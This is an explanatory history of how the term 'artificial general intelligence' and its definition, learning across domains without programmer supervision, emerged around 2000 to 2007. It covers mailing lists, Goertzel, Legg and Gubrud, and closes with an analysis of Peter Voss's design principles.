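# Defining artificial general intelligence as learning and problem-solving across domains without programmer supervision

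## The mailing lists, the AI of 2000 and the terms in dispute

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and solve problems in many domains, including problems its makers did not prepare it for. A domain is a field of problems with its own facts and regularities, such as chess or medical diagnosis. AI researchers had wanted to build such systems since the 1950s, but the name and the definition took hold only between about 2000 and 2007. Both came from a small group made up partly of researchers and partly of members of two transhumanist mailing lists, where people who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology argued about the future. The group contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning a system built or trained for one task or one kind of task. By their account, most existing AI was narrow.

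The definition sets three conditions. The system must learn, which means it improves through experience rather than merely running what its makers put in. It must do so across domains, and without a programmer preparing it for each new problem. These conditions are separate, since a program might learn backgammon superbly but nothing else, or it might cover fifty fields because a large staff typed in the facts.

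The closest published statement of this definition is in the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the book that gave the field its name, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two AI researchers with their own AGI design. By AGI they mean, "loosely speaking", systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can handle many sorts of complex problem in many contexts, and can learn to solve problems they knew nothing of when they were created. This explicitly includes learning and breadth, but not freedom from programmer supervision. Readers have to infer that condition from "autonomous", since a programmer could still patch a system to solve a problem it knew nothing of when it was created. The editors don't say how much autonomy is a "reasonable degree". They also ask for self-understanding, which goes beyond the three conditions,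 and they concede that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term".

The three-part wording condenses the work of several authors. In an April 2002 message, Goertzel offered a rough short version, a capacity for solving "a variety of complex problems in a variety of complex environments". His words survive in *Patterns and intelligence* (2002), a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who ran one of the two mailing lists. Goertzel's version includes breadth but doesn't mention learning or the programmer. Four months later Peter Voss, another AGI developer, published *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), a chapter meant for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Voss defines general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything" and says an AGI must acquire its knowledge and skills autonomously. The three conditions combine Voss's learning and autonomy with Goertzel's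 variety of problems.

### Extropians and SL4

The older of the two lists belonged to the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, devoted to boundless growth and overcoming the limits of biology, and named the British-born Max More as the prime mover. According to a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, evidently by More, he was one of two graduate students who started the Extropy Institute with no money. The same comment places the institute's email list in the early 1990s. *The Subculture*, a secondary history, dates the institute to 1990.

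The list's start is hard to date more exactly because in its first years only paying members could join, they could not pass postings on to anyone else, and nobody kept an archive. Yudkowsky was appalled to learn this in June 1999. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) mourned "five years" of lost postings from before 1996, which would put the start at about 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a searchable edition of the surviving archive, contains 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over about eight years, on subjects from Mars and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to morality and AI. Notable members included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson.

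Yudkowsky thought highly of the list but was impatient with it. In April 1999 he announced a smaller one for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported three standing complaints about the Extropians: they said too little about what to do now, none of them had the means to do it, and too many of the posts were poor. Members needed approval to join the new list and could not discuss philosophy or ethics there, though they could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal or name a principle as worth popularising.

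The next list, SL4, had room for theory. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which relies on the index of the list's archive. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* gives "around 2001", but a dated index is better evidence than a recollection. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how startling an imagined future is. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META*, explained that the scale measured what a person could contemplate calmly, not how much futurism they had read, as people often assumed. Someone at level 2 can think about exploring the galaxy without being shocked, while he put New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids can still impress them. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, told readers that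 they could identify their own level as the one where everything below seems boring and everything above seems flaky.

The list was for people at the top of that scale, and it was moderated accordingly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and it favored advanced topics over repeating the basics. SL4 never really separated from its parent, though. It held its first online chat on the Extropy Institute's server, and two years later SL4's chat page still noted "considerable overlap" between the people in its room and those in the Extropian one. A member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, names Hal Finney, Eric Drexler, Goertzel and Hanson among the big figures of those years, though the member was unsure who was on which list.

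The mailing list members and the AGI researchers were to a fair extent the same people. Goertzel was on SL4, where he and Yudkowsky debated what general intelligence is. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, whose planned title then began with "Real AI".

They wanted a word for more than task-specific software because of what they expected AI to do. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for a "seed AI" that would at first be less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. He set 2010 as the target, and preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise arrive first. Even the best chess program would not be a step toward such a system. According to the memoir, whether AGI was safe or dangerous by default was also an important topic on SL4, and there would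 have been little to say about the dangers of a chess program.

Yudkowsky saw a use for modest software. The same plan proposed to fund itself with what he called "mundane AI", beginning with an intelligent debugger for programmers. He objected to the theories behind earlier AI. He argued that its founders had tiny computers and small projects, so they adopted ideas of the mind that promised success on that scale, usually a few simple principles plus either a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. The one program he held up as a model was Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which he praised for its range, from playing games to designing circuits. In May 2000 he told the Extropians, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The theory had not arrived, but the phrase "general intelligence" was clearly in use on the lists before the book had settled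 on its title.

### What they were reacting to

Goertzel and Pennachin open their preface with a remark Minsky made in 2000, that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Their own examples of narrow AI are programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. According to the usual history, as told in Pei Wang's online introduction, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), AI began with the goal of building a thinking machine, several ambitious projects failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream gradually moved to special-purpose solutions, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Wang contributed to Goertzel and Pennachin's book and advocates general systems, but both critics and defenders of the change could accept this account.

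IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was the standard example. Engineers wrote its search routines, designed chips that did nothing but chess and, with grandmasters advising, tuned the formula that scored each position. None of this carried over to any other game. In almost every chess game it played, Deep Blue found moves without help in positions that nobody at IBM had ever seen, so it did solve new problems if each new position counts as one. But people who used the definition took "new problem" to mean a new *kind* of problem. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a later entry from the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, has the better phrasing: an AGI could learn even "domains it had no inkling of when it was switched on".

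Medical diagnosis was a central application of expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s. A programmer interviewed a specialist and wrote the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, which the program chained together to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote at Stanford in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. The Stanford group later removed the medical rules and reused the rule-chaining program in other fields, but people still had to write the new rules.

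Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984 after Eurisko, was an attempt to overcome narrowness through the sheer volume of its knowledge. The project's premise was that a general AI needs the common sense that people take for granted, and that people would have to encode it. In the project description that Wang quotes, the team expected to enter at least a million facts, on society, weather, money, health care, history and much else, in a formal language designed for the purpose. Cyc therefore aimed to be broad, unlike Deep Blue, which was built for one task. But it fell short of the definition because it relied on people to write down the facts of each new domain.

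The oldest of these programs was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. They wanted to keep the method of solving problems separate from the subject matter. The program compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If that operation could not yet be applied, the program made applying it a sub-goal. The same method worked on logic exercises and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. But a person first had to describe each problem to the program, giving the possible states, the permitted operations and a table of which operations reduce which differences. The program also did not learn, so solving one problem did not make it better at the next.

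### Programmer supervision is not supervised learning

For this definition, "programmer supervision" has to mean that a programmer supplies the knowledge, code or corrections a system requires for each new task. It is easy to confuse with "supervised learning", the technical term for training a system on examples labelled with the right answer, such as images of handwritten digits paired with the correct digits. Programmer supervision concerns who prepares the system and how often, rather than the form of the training signal.

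Programmer supervision and supervised learning can each occur without the other. Deep Blue's programmers supervised nearly everything about it, but it relied very little on labelled examples. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself, with no one marking its moves right or wrong. Yet Tesauro had chosen the game, written its rules into the software and decided how to present the board to the network, and a programmer would have had to do all that again for another game. By contrast, when staff in an unfamiliar workplace show a machine objects and tell it their names, the machine is doing supervised learning in the full technical sense, with no programmer involved. The definition allows this kind of teaching, as does a 2007 formula that Wang quotes from a paper with Goertzel, in which an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem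 in any domain, given proper experience".

In 2000, makers prepared a system mostly by writing code and entering knowledge by hand. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a present-day entry from the engineers' association, keeps the contrast with narrow AI but refers to problems a system "was trained or engineered to solve" and calls for skill to transfer "without task-specific retraining". When makers train a system on an enormous body of text, it is hard to say which problems they prepared it for. They may have prepared it for every subject in the text, or only for those they had in mind. People who accept all three conditions disagree about this, and about whether a system that already does well in very many domains must also show that it can learn another one after its makers have finished with it.

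Human intelligence is the other point of dispute. None of the three conditions mentions it, and Goertzel and Pennachin rejected the label "Human-Level Intelligence", arguing that people's competence varies too much from task to task to set a level for machines designed differently. Wang observes that every AGI project is nonetheless inspired by human intelligence, though the projects try to reproduce different aspects of it.

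## How the name "artificial general intelligence" was chosen

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland's physics department wrote in 1997 for a Foresight Institute conference. Gubrud argued that two coming technologies would make peace between well-armed states unstable. One was advanced AI, and the other was the "assembler", a molecular machine that would build copies of itself as well as products, including weapons.

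AI mattered to Gubrud's argument because people had always slowed arms races down. During the Cold War even highly motivated engineers and soldiers got tired, made mistakes and went home at night, and some resisted. A machine that takes over one job doesn't remove this limit, because people still do all the other jobs. Automation had always lacked "a general replacement for the human brain", Gubrud wrote. A state that had one could run its mines, factories and armies without people and send them all to war "without delay or resistance". It could also copy the software as often as it liked, whereas educating a human expert takes about twenty years.

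Because of this worry, he defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain. They could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and do the work of a human mind in nearly every part of industry and war. They didn't have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

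Only the word "acquire" in Gubrud's definition refers to learning, and he doesn't say how a system would acquire its knowledge or how much help it could have. Suppose a defence ministry hired ten thousand programmers to write separate software for mining, flying, intelligence analysis and every other job, and then combined it. If the result could stand in for people everywhere, it would do everything that alarmed Gubrud, but it would not be an AGI in the later sense, because programmers had prepared it for each domain. A system that could learn any subject, but only as well as a ten-year-old, would satisfy the later definition but be useless for planning a battle.

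Gubrud used the phrase in the same paper as "advanced artificial intelligence", "humanoid artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI", all for much the same thing, and wasn't proposing a name for a field. Some of Foresight's readers were also on the mailing lists, so some list members may have seen the phrase in 1997, but Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's use only years after he had begun using the phrase himself.

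### From "real AI" to AGI

Goertzel first called the goal "real AI". Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, described the system that his company, Webmind Inc., had been building until the company failed in March 2001 in the slump in technology start-ups. He used the term to mean programs with "general intelligence, self-awareness, autonomy, integrated cognition, perception and action". He complained that most AI research dealt with highly specialised problems that were small aspects of intelligence.

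Goertzel expected the first version of Webmind to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though better than them in many particular domains, so by "real" he did not mean "as good as a person". He thought he could finish this version within nine to 24 months if he found the money. It would not have been a general replacement for the human brain, so his idea differed from Gubrud's from the start.

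The same essay includes Voss's estimate of how few people shared the goal. According to Voss, 80% of AI researchers didn't believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of specific skills. Of those who did believe in it, 80% thought it was impossible or a long way off. Of the remainder, 80% worked on domain-specific projects anyway, for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those left had the wrong conceptual framework. The repeated figure is obviously rhetorical, but multiplying the percentages leaves about one AI researcher in 600. Such a small minority could hardly keep calling their work "AI" and expect others to understand what they meant.

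Several of the people who discussed a new name had worked at Webmind. Pennachin had been its vice-president of research and development, and Wang its first paid employee. Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, had worked there in the late 1990s. Around 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and Pennachin began collecting chapters for their book, which they gave the working title "Real AI". Goertzel worried that this was too provocative. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said that "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He also did narrow AI work himself, applying machine learning to genomic data.

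He therefore emailed friends to ask for a better name. In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, an extract from a 2020 interview, he recalled that they discussed "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". Wang wanted "general artificial intelligence", the word order in Chinese, but the others thought Americans would hear the abbreviation GAI as "gay".

There is some doubt about who suggested the term. Goertzel (2011) credited Legg in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and again in the 2013 interview. By 2020 he was less sure, saying that it was "either Shane Legg or Peter Voss" and that perhaps each of them thought he had invented it. Voss, however, told an Intel podcast in 2024 that he, Goertzel and Legg had tried out different titles and settled on this one together in 2002. A blog post, *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), summarises Voss's 2017 account, in which the same three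 people select the term.

Legg probably suggested the name and the others agreed to it, which would reconcile these versions. Goertzel names Legg without hesitation in both of his earlier accounts, and Voss describes a joint decision. Voss leaves out Pennachin, who was editing the book and presumably had a say in its title.

On 21 April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft of his chapter in a mailing-list post that gave the forthcoming book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase was therefore in use by that date, which agrees with everyone's memory of 2001 or 2002. But in Goertzel's account the new phrase replaced "Real AI", while the title in the post contains both. The editors may have first put Legg's suggestion in the subtitle and later made it the main title. Or the phrase may already have been in the subtitle when Goertzel asked for help, and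 Legg saw that it would make a better title.

"General intelligence" was already a familiar phrase on the lists, so somebody only had to put "artificial" in front of it.

Goertzel and Voss both recall that the book came out in 2005, but its copyright date is 2007, and the 2019 blog post cites an Amazon listing that gives February 2007. The publisher may have planned it for 2005, which would explain the shared mistake. Histories that rely on their recollections date the book two years too early.

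In the book, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work "has not been given a name before" and that they now "christen it" AGI. They seem to have believed this, although Gubrud's paper was by then ten years old. Someone later told Goertzel about the paper, and he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference. He has dated that meeting to both 2009 and 2010, but 2009 is correct because the 2010 conference was the third. Goertzel now says that he spread the term but didn't coin it. The phrase is so plain that two people could plausibly have arrived at it separately.

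### Why not "strong AI"?

Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for nearly the same goal. Goertzel didn't adopt the term, partly because its opposite is "weak AI", which he thought was "needlessly insulting" to the people who built existing systems. He added that calling those systems weak could also be untrue, since Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil had avoided the insult by contrasting strong AI with narrow AI, so Goertzel's only objection to his usage was that "strong" and "narrow" aren't opposites. Contrasting them hides the difference between strength and breadth. Deep Blue was strong and narrow, while the first Webmind, by Goertzel's own forecast, would have been broad and fairly weak.

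His second and better reason was that "strong AI" already had another meaning. The philosopher John Searle had introduced the term in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Goertzel paraphrased this thesis loosely, in 2011 as the claim that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it has one, and in 2020 as the claim that digital computers could be truly conscious. On any of these readings, Searle's question differs from Kurzweil's, because a machine might learn every subject without having a mind, or have some experience but only be able to play chess. If the group had called its goal "strong AI", it would have had to explain each time that it was making no claim about consciousness.

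The new name has not entirely prevented that confusion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, complained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or want to know whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

### The g factor and the three doubtful words

Goertzel liked the term "artificial general intelligence" because it was obviously connected with the familiar term "AI" and because it echoed the g factor in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing patterns of shapes. Psychologists account for this with a single statistical factor, g or "general intelligence", which IQ tests are supposed to measure.

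In 2020 Goertzel said that the name's echo of g, the general factor of intelligence, had been part of Legg's and Voss's reasoning. Voss knew about cognitive testing because he had helped develop a test in South Africa while studying intelligence. The consultancy Earley, summarising Voss's account, reports that "general" was meant to suggest both g and broad applicability.

The g factor made the name sound familiar to psychologists, but it has little to do with what the group wanted to build, and the definition took nothing from it. Psychologists derive g from how scores vary among many people who take the same tests. It helps to rank those people, but it doesn't measure how many subjects any one of them could learn, or whether a machine could learn them without a programmer. Goertzel had made a similar point in 2001, when he explained why Webmind had no IQ test. He wrote that such tests work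 fairly well within one culture and much worse across cultures, and that nobody could even begin to design one for machines until there were many intelligent programs of the same type.

Goertzel has never liked the name and has criticised each of its words. "Artificial" suggests an artifice, or tool, whereas he hoped to build agents with purposes of their own. He also dislikes the contrast with "natural", because people and their machines are both part of nature. He said "engineered" would be more accurate if the point is that someone designed the system and evolution didn't. He prefers "synthetic intelligence", a term the AI researcher Joscha Bach also favours, but it never caught on.

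His doubt about "general" affects the definition more. He wrote in 2011 that no real system will be totally general, because every system will have limits and will be better at some kinds of problem than others. But one system can still be more general than another, and in a paper for the 2010 AGI conference he defined generality formally and separated it from degree of intelligence. On this view generality is a matter of degree, and the name misleads by suggesting that a system either has it or lacks it. The definition is more careful because it asks for "many" domains rather than all, but it gives no number.

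Goertzel thought that nobody had a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" meant outside some very abstract mathematics. Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions. Goertzel's own, which he was already using at Webmind, concerned achieving complex goals in complex environments. He still kept the name because everyone had heard of AI and people with a technical background seemed to understand "AGI" at once.

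### How the name spread

Musser describes AGI as the "banner" of a stubborn group of researchers during the AI winter of the 1990s, when funding and interest were low. The group existed then, but it didn't have the name until 2002. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was likely to be thought "a nutcase". A sober technical name was useful to people with that reputation, and they started using it before the book was published.

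Goertzel ran a mailing list called "agi", where researchers and enthusiasts, some of them from SL4, argued about designs. In 2006, before the book that introduced the name was in print, a workshop on artificial general intelligence met in Bethesda, Maryland. The workshop led to an annual conference, which began at the University of Memphis in 2008. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scientific society of the field that Goertzel had accused of neglecting real AI, sponsored that first meeting. The second took place in Arlington, Virginia, in 2009, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* began publication that December with Wang as its editor.

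In 2011 Goertzel reported that Kurzweil still liked the term "strong AI" but now sometimes used "AGI" as well. Kurzweil also sponsored the AGI conferences of 2010, 2011 and 2012. The 2011 conference was held at Google's headquarters.

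## Peter Voss: general intelligence as the ability to learn anything

Voss was using the new name by the end of 2001, a little earlier than he later remembered. On 10 December he told the SL4 list that he was starting a company to build and sell a "general intelligence software engine", probably the first. Voss (2001), in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, was looking for programmers and said they didn't need AI experience. Thirteen days later, Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, invited partners, employees and investors to one-day sessions on his "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)". When he published his essay in August 2002, he was already building a prototype. The essay is therefore partly a definition and partly a prospectus for the company, and he left out some of the algorithms because the company owned them.

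Among early accounts of AGI, Voss's comes closest to requiring that a system learn new domains without a programmer preparing it for each one.

### Acquiring skills rather than having them

Voss defines intelligence broadly as the ability to achieve goals. The more complex and novel the situations an entity can cope with, the more intelligent it is. He defines general intelligence more narrowly, as the domain-independent skills an entity needs to acquire domain-specific ones. Domain-independent skills include noticing that two patterns are alike, and trying an action and remembering the result. Reading X-rays is a domain-specific skill. Voss classes speech recognition, expert systems, databases of facts and optimisation algorithms as specialised, however well they work.

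A system's general intelligence therefore depends on what it can learn, regardless of what it already knows. In a December 2005 lecture, Voss (2006) observed that dictionaries contain a lot of knowledge but aren't intelligent. By the same reasoning, a program that has expert knowledge of fifty fields but can't learn a fifty-first is less general than a program that starts with no knowledge of these fields but could learn any of them.

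In practice it is hard to separate the ability to learn from existing knowledge, because a student who knows algebra learns physics faster. Voss partly accounts for this. Elsewhere in the same lecture, *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (2006), he described a "ready to learn" threshold, an idea from developmental psychology, at which a system has enough competence and background knowledge to "hit the books" by itself. Before that, presumably, it needs a good deal of human help. A fair comparison between two systems would have to allow for what each knew at the start, and Voss offers no way to do this.

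### Autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive

Voss sets three requirements for the learning. It must be autonomous, meaning that the system learns both from mere exposure to what it senses and by exploring and experimenting. He calls the exploratory kind "self-supervised", by which he means that the system acts to find things out. AI developers now mostly use that term for training a system to predict missing parts of its data, such as the next word of a text.

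Voss also requires learning to be goal-directed. The goals can change, and they make the learning selective, which is necessary because the world contains far more detail than any system could use. A program that stored every frame from a camera would be learning without a teacher, but it wouldn't meet this requirement.

Finally, learning must be adaptive. New knowledge has to fit with the old, and the system has to keep adjusting as its goals and surroundings change. What it has learned should also help it acquire entirely new kinds of abilities. A program that forgot chess while learning backgammon would fail this requirement.

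Voss sums up the practical benefit by saying that capabilities are "learned, not coded", meaning that nobody changes the program when the system takes on a new job. This criterion is much more definite than the "autonomous self-control" in Goertzel and Pennachin's preface, because anyone with access to the source code can check whether it has changed.

However, Cyc would satisfy the rule if "coded" were taken literally to refer only to the program, because Cyc's staff could type in a million facts without changing the program that reasoned with them. Voss closes this loophole with a set of design choices.

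### What people may not do for the system

Voss lists twelve choices that set his project apart from most AI work. Several concern the quickest way to build the system, such as engineering it rather than letting it evolve. Four of the twelve limit what people may do for the system, and his argument depends on these.

Voss wants systems to acquire knowledge themselves rather than have it loaded from databases. Knowledge that people type in costs money to collect and more to maintain, because it goes out of date, whereas a system that can learn can also correct what it knows. He criticizes Cyc for having no mechanism for acquiring knowledge by itself, and adds that if AGI is possible, much of the work on such databases "will be wasted". That is a fair inference, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that AGI is possible. In 2002 he called the evidence that it is possible, "presented here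 and elsewhere", overwhelming. The version that Goertzel and Pennachin printed in 2007 still describes the evidence as seemingly overwhelming but omits those quoted words.

The system should also choose its own data. Developers usually select and format the data before a program sees any of it, which improves the results. Voss objects that "this additional intelligence resides in the human, not the software". An engineer who crops every photograph so that only the tumour is visible has done the part of the job that required knowing where to look. Voss intended his system to control where it looked and in how much detail. He has held this view for two decades. Earley reports him as saying that the intelligence in both Deep Blue and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 belongs to the programmer or data scientist.

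His third choice is incremental learning, in which the system learns from each encounter while it is working. In batch learning, by contrast, developers train a system on a complete set of examples and then put it to work with its knowledge fixed. If the world changes, they have to retrain it, so the system still depends on them even if they never write another line of code.

The last of the four is about concepts. For Voss, a concept should be a region in a space of features, such as size, shape and movement, which the system marks out for itself from what it perceives. The boundaries should shift with the context. A toy dog should qualify as a dog when a child asks for it, but not when a vet counts the patients. He thinks that concepts a programmer writes by hand, such as a symbol for "dog" linked to "animal" and "fur", are brittle, and that they lack meaning because they don't come from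 perception. In a passage he wrote with Legg, he makes the same criticism of Novamente, Goertzel's successor to Webmind. He calls it probably the closest project to his own, but objects that its designers had hard-coded the high-level reasoning.

The requirement to form concepts from perception is much more of an engineering bet than the other three, since "the ability to learn anything" allows for a learner that starts with some hand-made concepts and revises them. Language models have since supported about half of the bet. They form their concepts from data and use them with considerable sensitivity to context, much as Voss wanted, but the early ones did this from text alone, with no senses and no chance to explore.

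### From sorting pictures to running a lathe

Suppose a factory has a program that uses photographs to sort metal parts into sound and faulty. The owner now wants the program to run the lathe that cuts the parts.

For a typical narrow program of 2002, a programmer has picked the measurements that matter, such as the width of a hole or the straightness of an edge, and trained a classifier on labelled photographs to output either "sound" or "faulty". Hardly any of this helps with the lathe. The input is now a stream of changing sensor readings, and the output has to be a sequence of motor commands. Nobody can label each command right or wrong, because the effect of a bad one may show up only in the finished part. The programmer has to write routines for the sensors, work out how cutting speed and tool wear affect the metal, write the control rules and test them all. If the owner buys a different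 sort of lathe, much of this work has to be redone.

In Voss's design, the central engine does not change. Someone attaches "probes", the pluggable modules through which the system senses and acts, with one for the lathe's gauges and one for its controls. An operator sets the goal and arranges feedback on whether a part came out well. The system then tries things out, at first more or less at random, while the operator demonstrates useful moves. It strengthens the links between situations and the actions that worked in them. It stores everything it learns in a single network, so what it already knows about faulty parts should help it judge its own cutting.

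This saves work, but a programmer still has some to do. If no probe exists for this lathe, someone has to write one, and the choice of which features it extracts affects what the system can notice. Voss meant to develop and test his system in virtual worlds, and since random movements would ruin a real lathe, someone would have to program a virtual one. He also allows people to create sequences of actions at design time with a "configuration script". An operator who used the script to specify every movement of the cutting tool would effectively be programming the lathe. The rule therefore needs a distinction between connecting a system to a domain and giving it competence there. A camera driver is clearly part of the connection and a list of cutting movements is clearly competence, but a feature extractor tuned to metal edges could be either.

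Voss himself proposed more modest tests, three simulated jobs that the same engine had to do without any intervention by a programmer. A security monitor had to learn what a quiet building looks like by watching it, and learn minor disturbances from samples. A "sight assistant" had to name at least a hundred objects and move its eye on spoken command, with a trainer teaching it the words. A maze explorer had to find hidden rewards among moving obstacles. Voss admitted that other programs had done all of these things many times. He thought the absence of task-specific programming was new: "It is not what is being done, but how it is done." An observer who saw only the finished performances would have to inspect the code or set a fourth task to tell his system from three narrow ones.

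### Reflexes, dogs and people

Voss treats generality as a matter of degree. Genetically fixed responses, which don't adapt at all, are at the bottom of his scale. A dog ranks well above them because it can learn a great deal about its surroundings and the people in them. Self-aware, general human learning is at the top.

On this scale, a system can be quite general and still be far below human level. Voss would count a machine that learned as flexibly as a dog as an advance toward AGI, even though it couldn't do a company's accounts. He would consider it a bigger advance than a program that did the accounts perfectly by following rules an accountant had written. The program would rank higher under Gubrud's definition, which describes machines that replace people.

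The scale also determined his plan of work. He aimed first at the cognitive level of an animal because he thought the step from there to a person was fairly small. He cited the genetic similarity between people and the higher animals, and the short time evolution took to get from one to the other. He therefore considered pursuing language, formal logic or robotics at that stage a "costly sideshow". He also thought rich senses and a capable body were inessential, since Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking had managed without them. According to Goertzel and Pennachin, his team spoke of building ever more complex "virtual primates", which perceived and acted on the Windows desktop of a PC.

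Voss arranges reflexes, dogs and people along a continuum. When he then argues against evolving an AGI, he says that no known function measures general intelligence "along a single continuum", so evolution would have nothing to optimise. These views are consistent if the continuum exists but nobody knows how to measure a system's exact place on it. The scale would then be reliable only for obvious cases, and we couldn't use it to place a system that learns new games faster than a person but new manual skills more slowly than a dog.

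### What generality costs

Many people who want to build general systems present generality as pure gain. Voss concedes that it comes at a "hefty efficiency price". If Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, he says, it would not have become chess champion, all other things being equal. (The 2007 text says, more accurately, that it would not have beaten a world champion.)

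This is hard to dispute if other things are equal. IBM had a fixed number of engineers and a fixed amount of hardware, and each chip it devoted to air traffic would have been one fewer for searching chess positions. But the example is mostly about a system that does many things, while Voss was discussing one that can learn them. A learner needs machinery for problems it may never meet, and must find out by trial what a specialist's designers already knew. How much this holds it back depends on the method of learning and the computing power available. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one method, given only the rules, and beat the best specialised programs at all three. Its developers had to train a separate copy for each game and used thousands of special chips, but the result shows that a more general method need not be weaker than the specialists.

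Voss thought the trade-off was worthwhile because engineers would solve the problem of learning once instead of solving a new problem for every domain. This would benefit a customer with a hundred different jobs to automate, but a customer with only one would do better with a specialised system, at least until the general one caught up.

### Assumptions and allowances

Voss says the idea of general intelligence is "quite controversial", but he declines to argue the point and takes the existence of domain-independent abilities "as a given". He cites an article by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson on the g factor. This is weak evidence for his purpose, because g describes differences between people and doesn't show that each person learns everything with the same small set of skills.

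Voss has a better argument in the passage he wrote with Legg. Many researchers who built robots held that intelligence is always specific to an ecological niche, as a frog's is to catching flies. Voss and Legg reply that people deal with a wide range of problems far outside anything that could be called a human niche. Human learning does have a very wide reach, since nobody's ancestors evolved to fly aircraft or prove theorems. But Voss also needs that reach to come from a few general components if he is to build them and have the system learn the rest, and the argument doesn't show this. Many specialised abilities, working together and reused for new purposes, might produce the same range. Some critics go further and deny that any intelligence is general.

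The word "autonomous" might also seem to be a weak point, because Voss allows quite a lot of human involvement. Operators can train the system to recognise objects and to behave in particular ways. Its goals may be hard-wired, come from outside, or arise within the system. In the maze test, the experimenters decide in advance which objects are good and which are bad.

None of this contradicts Voss's position, which excludes only the need for a programmer each time the system learns something new. The system can still work toward goals that people have chosen for it, as an apprentice does for an employer.

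His promise of savings is easier to challenge. He said that AGI could greatly reduce the time and cost of programming, or even eliminate them. He is right if a system needs only a few demonstrations for each new task. But if it needs thousands, or lessons that only experts on that system know how to prepare, the owner has replaced programmers with teachers, who may be no cheaper. Phrases like "operator-trained" don't distinguish between these cases, and the essay sets no limit on the amount of teaching. Voss also acknowledged that in the first phase of what he, like Yudkowsky, called seed AI, people code the basic skills that the system uses to learn everything else.

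### What became of the prototype

The company became Adaptive A.I. Inc., or a2i2. In 2002 its software ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and could process several complex patterns a second against a store of more than a million features. That December, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) advertised for one or two people to design training and testing tasks, with payment mainly in "equity and satisfaction". The editor who introduced Voss's 2005 lecture reported that Voss expected AGI to transform human life within three to six years.

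The company completed a first engine in 2008, and the business that grew out of it, SmartAction, supplied automated agents for call centres. According to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss felt that the commercial work had helped to validate his approach but had turned the company entirely toward specific solutions for its customers. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. Capacity (2024), which sells customer-service software, announced in July 2024 that it had bought SmartAction.

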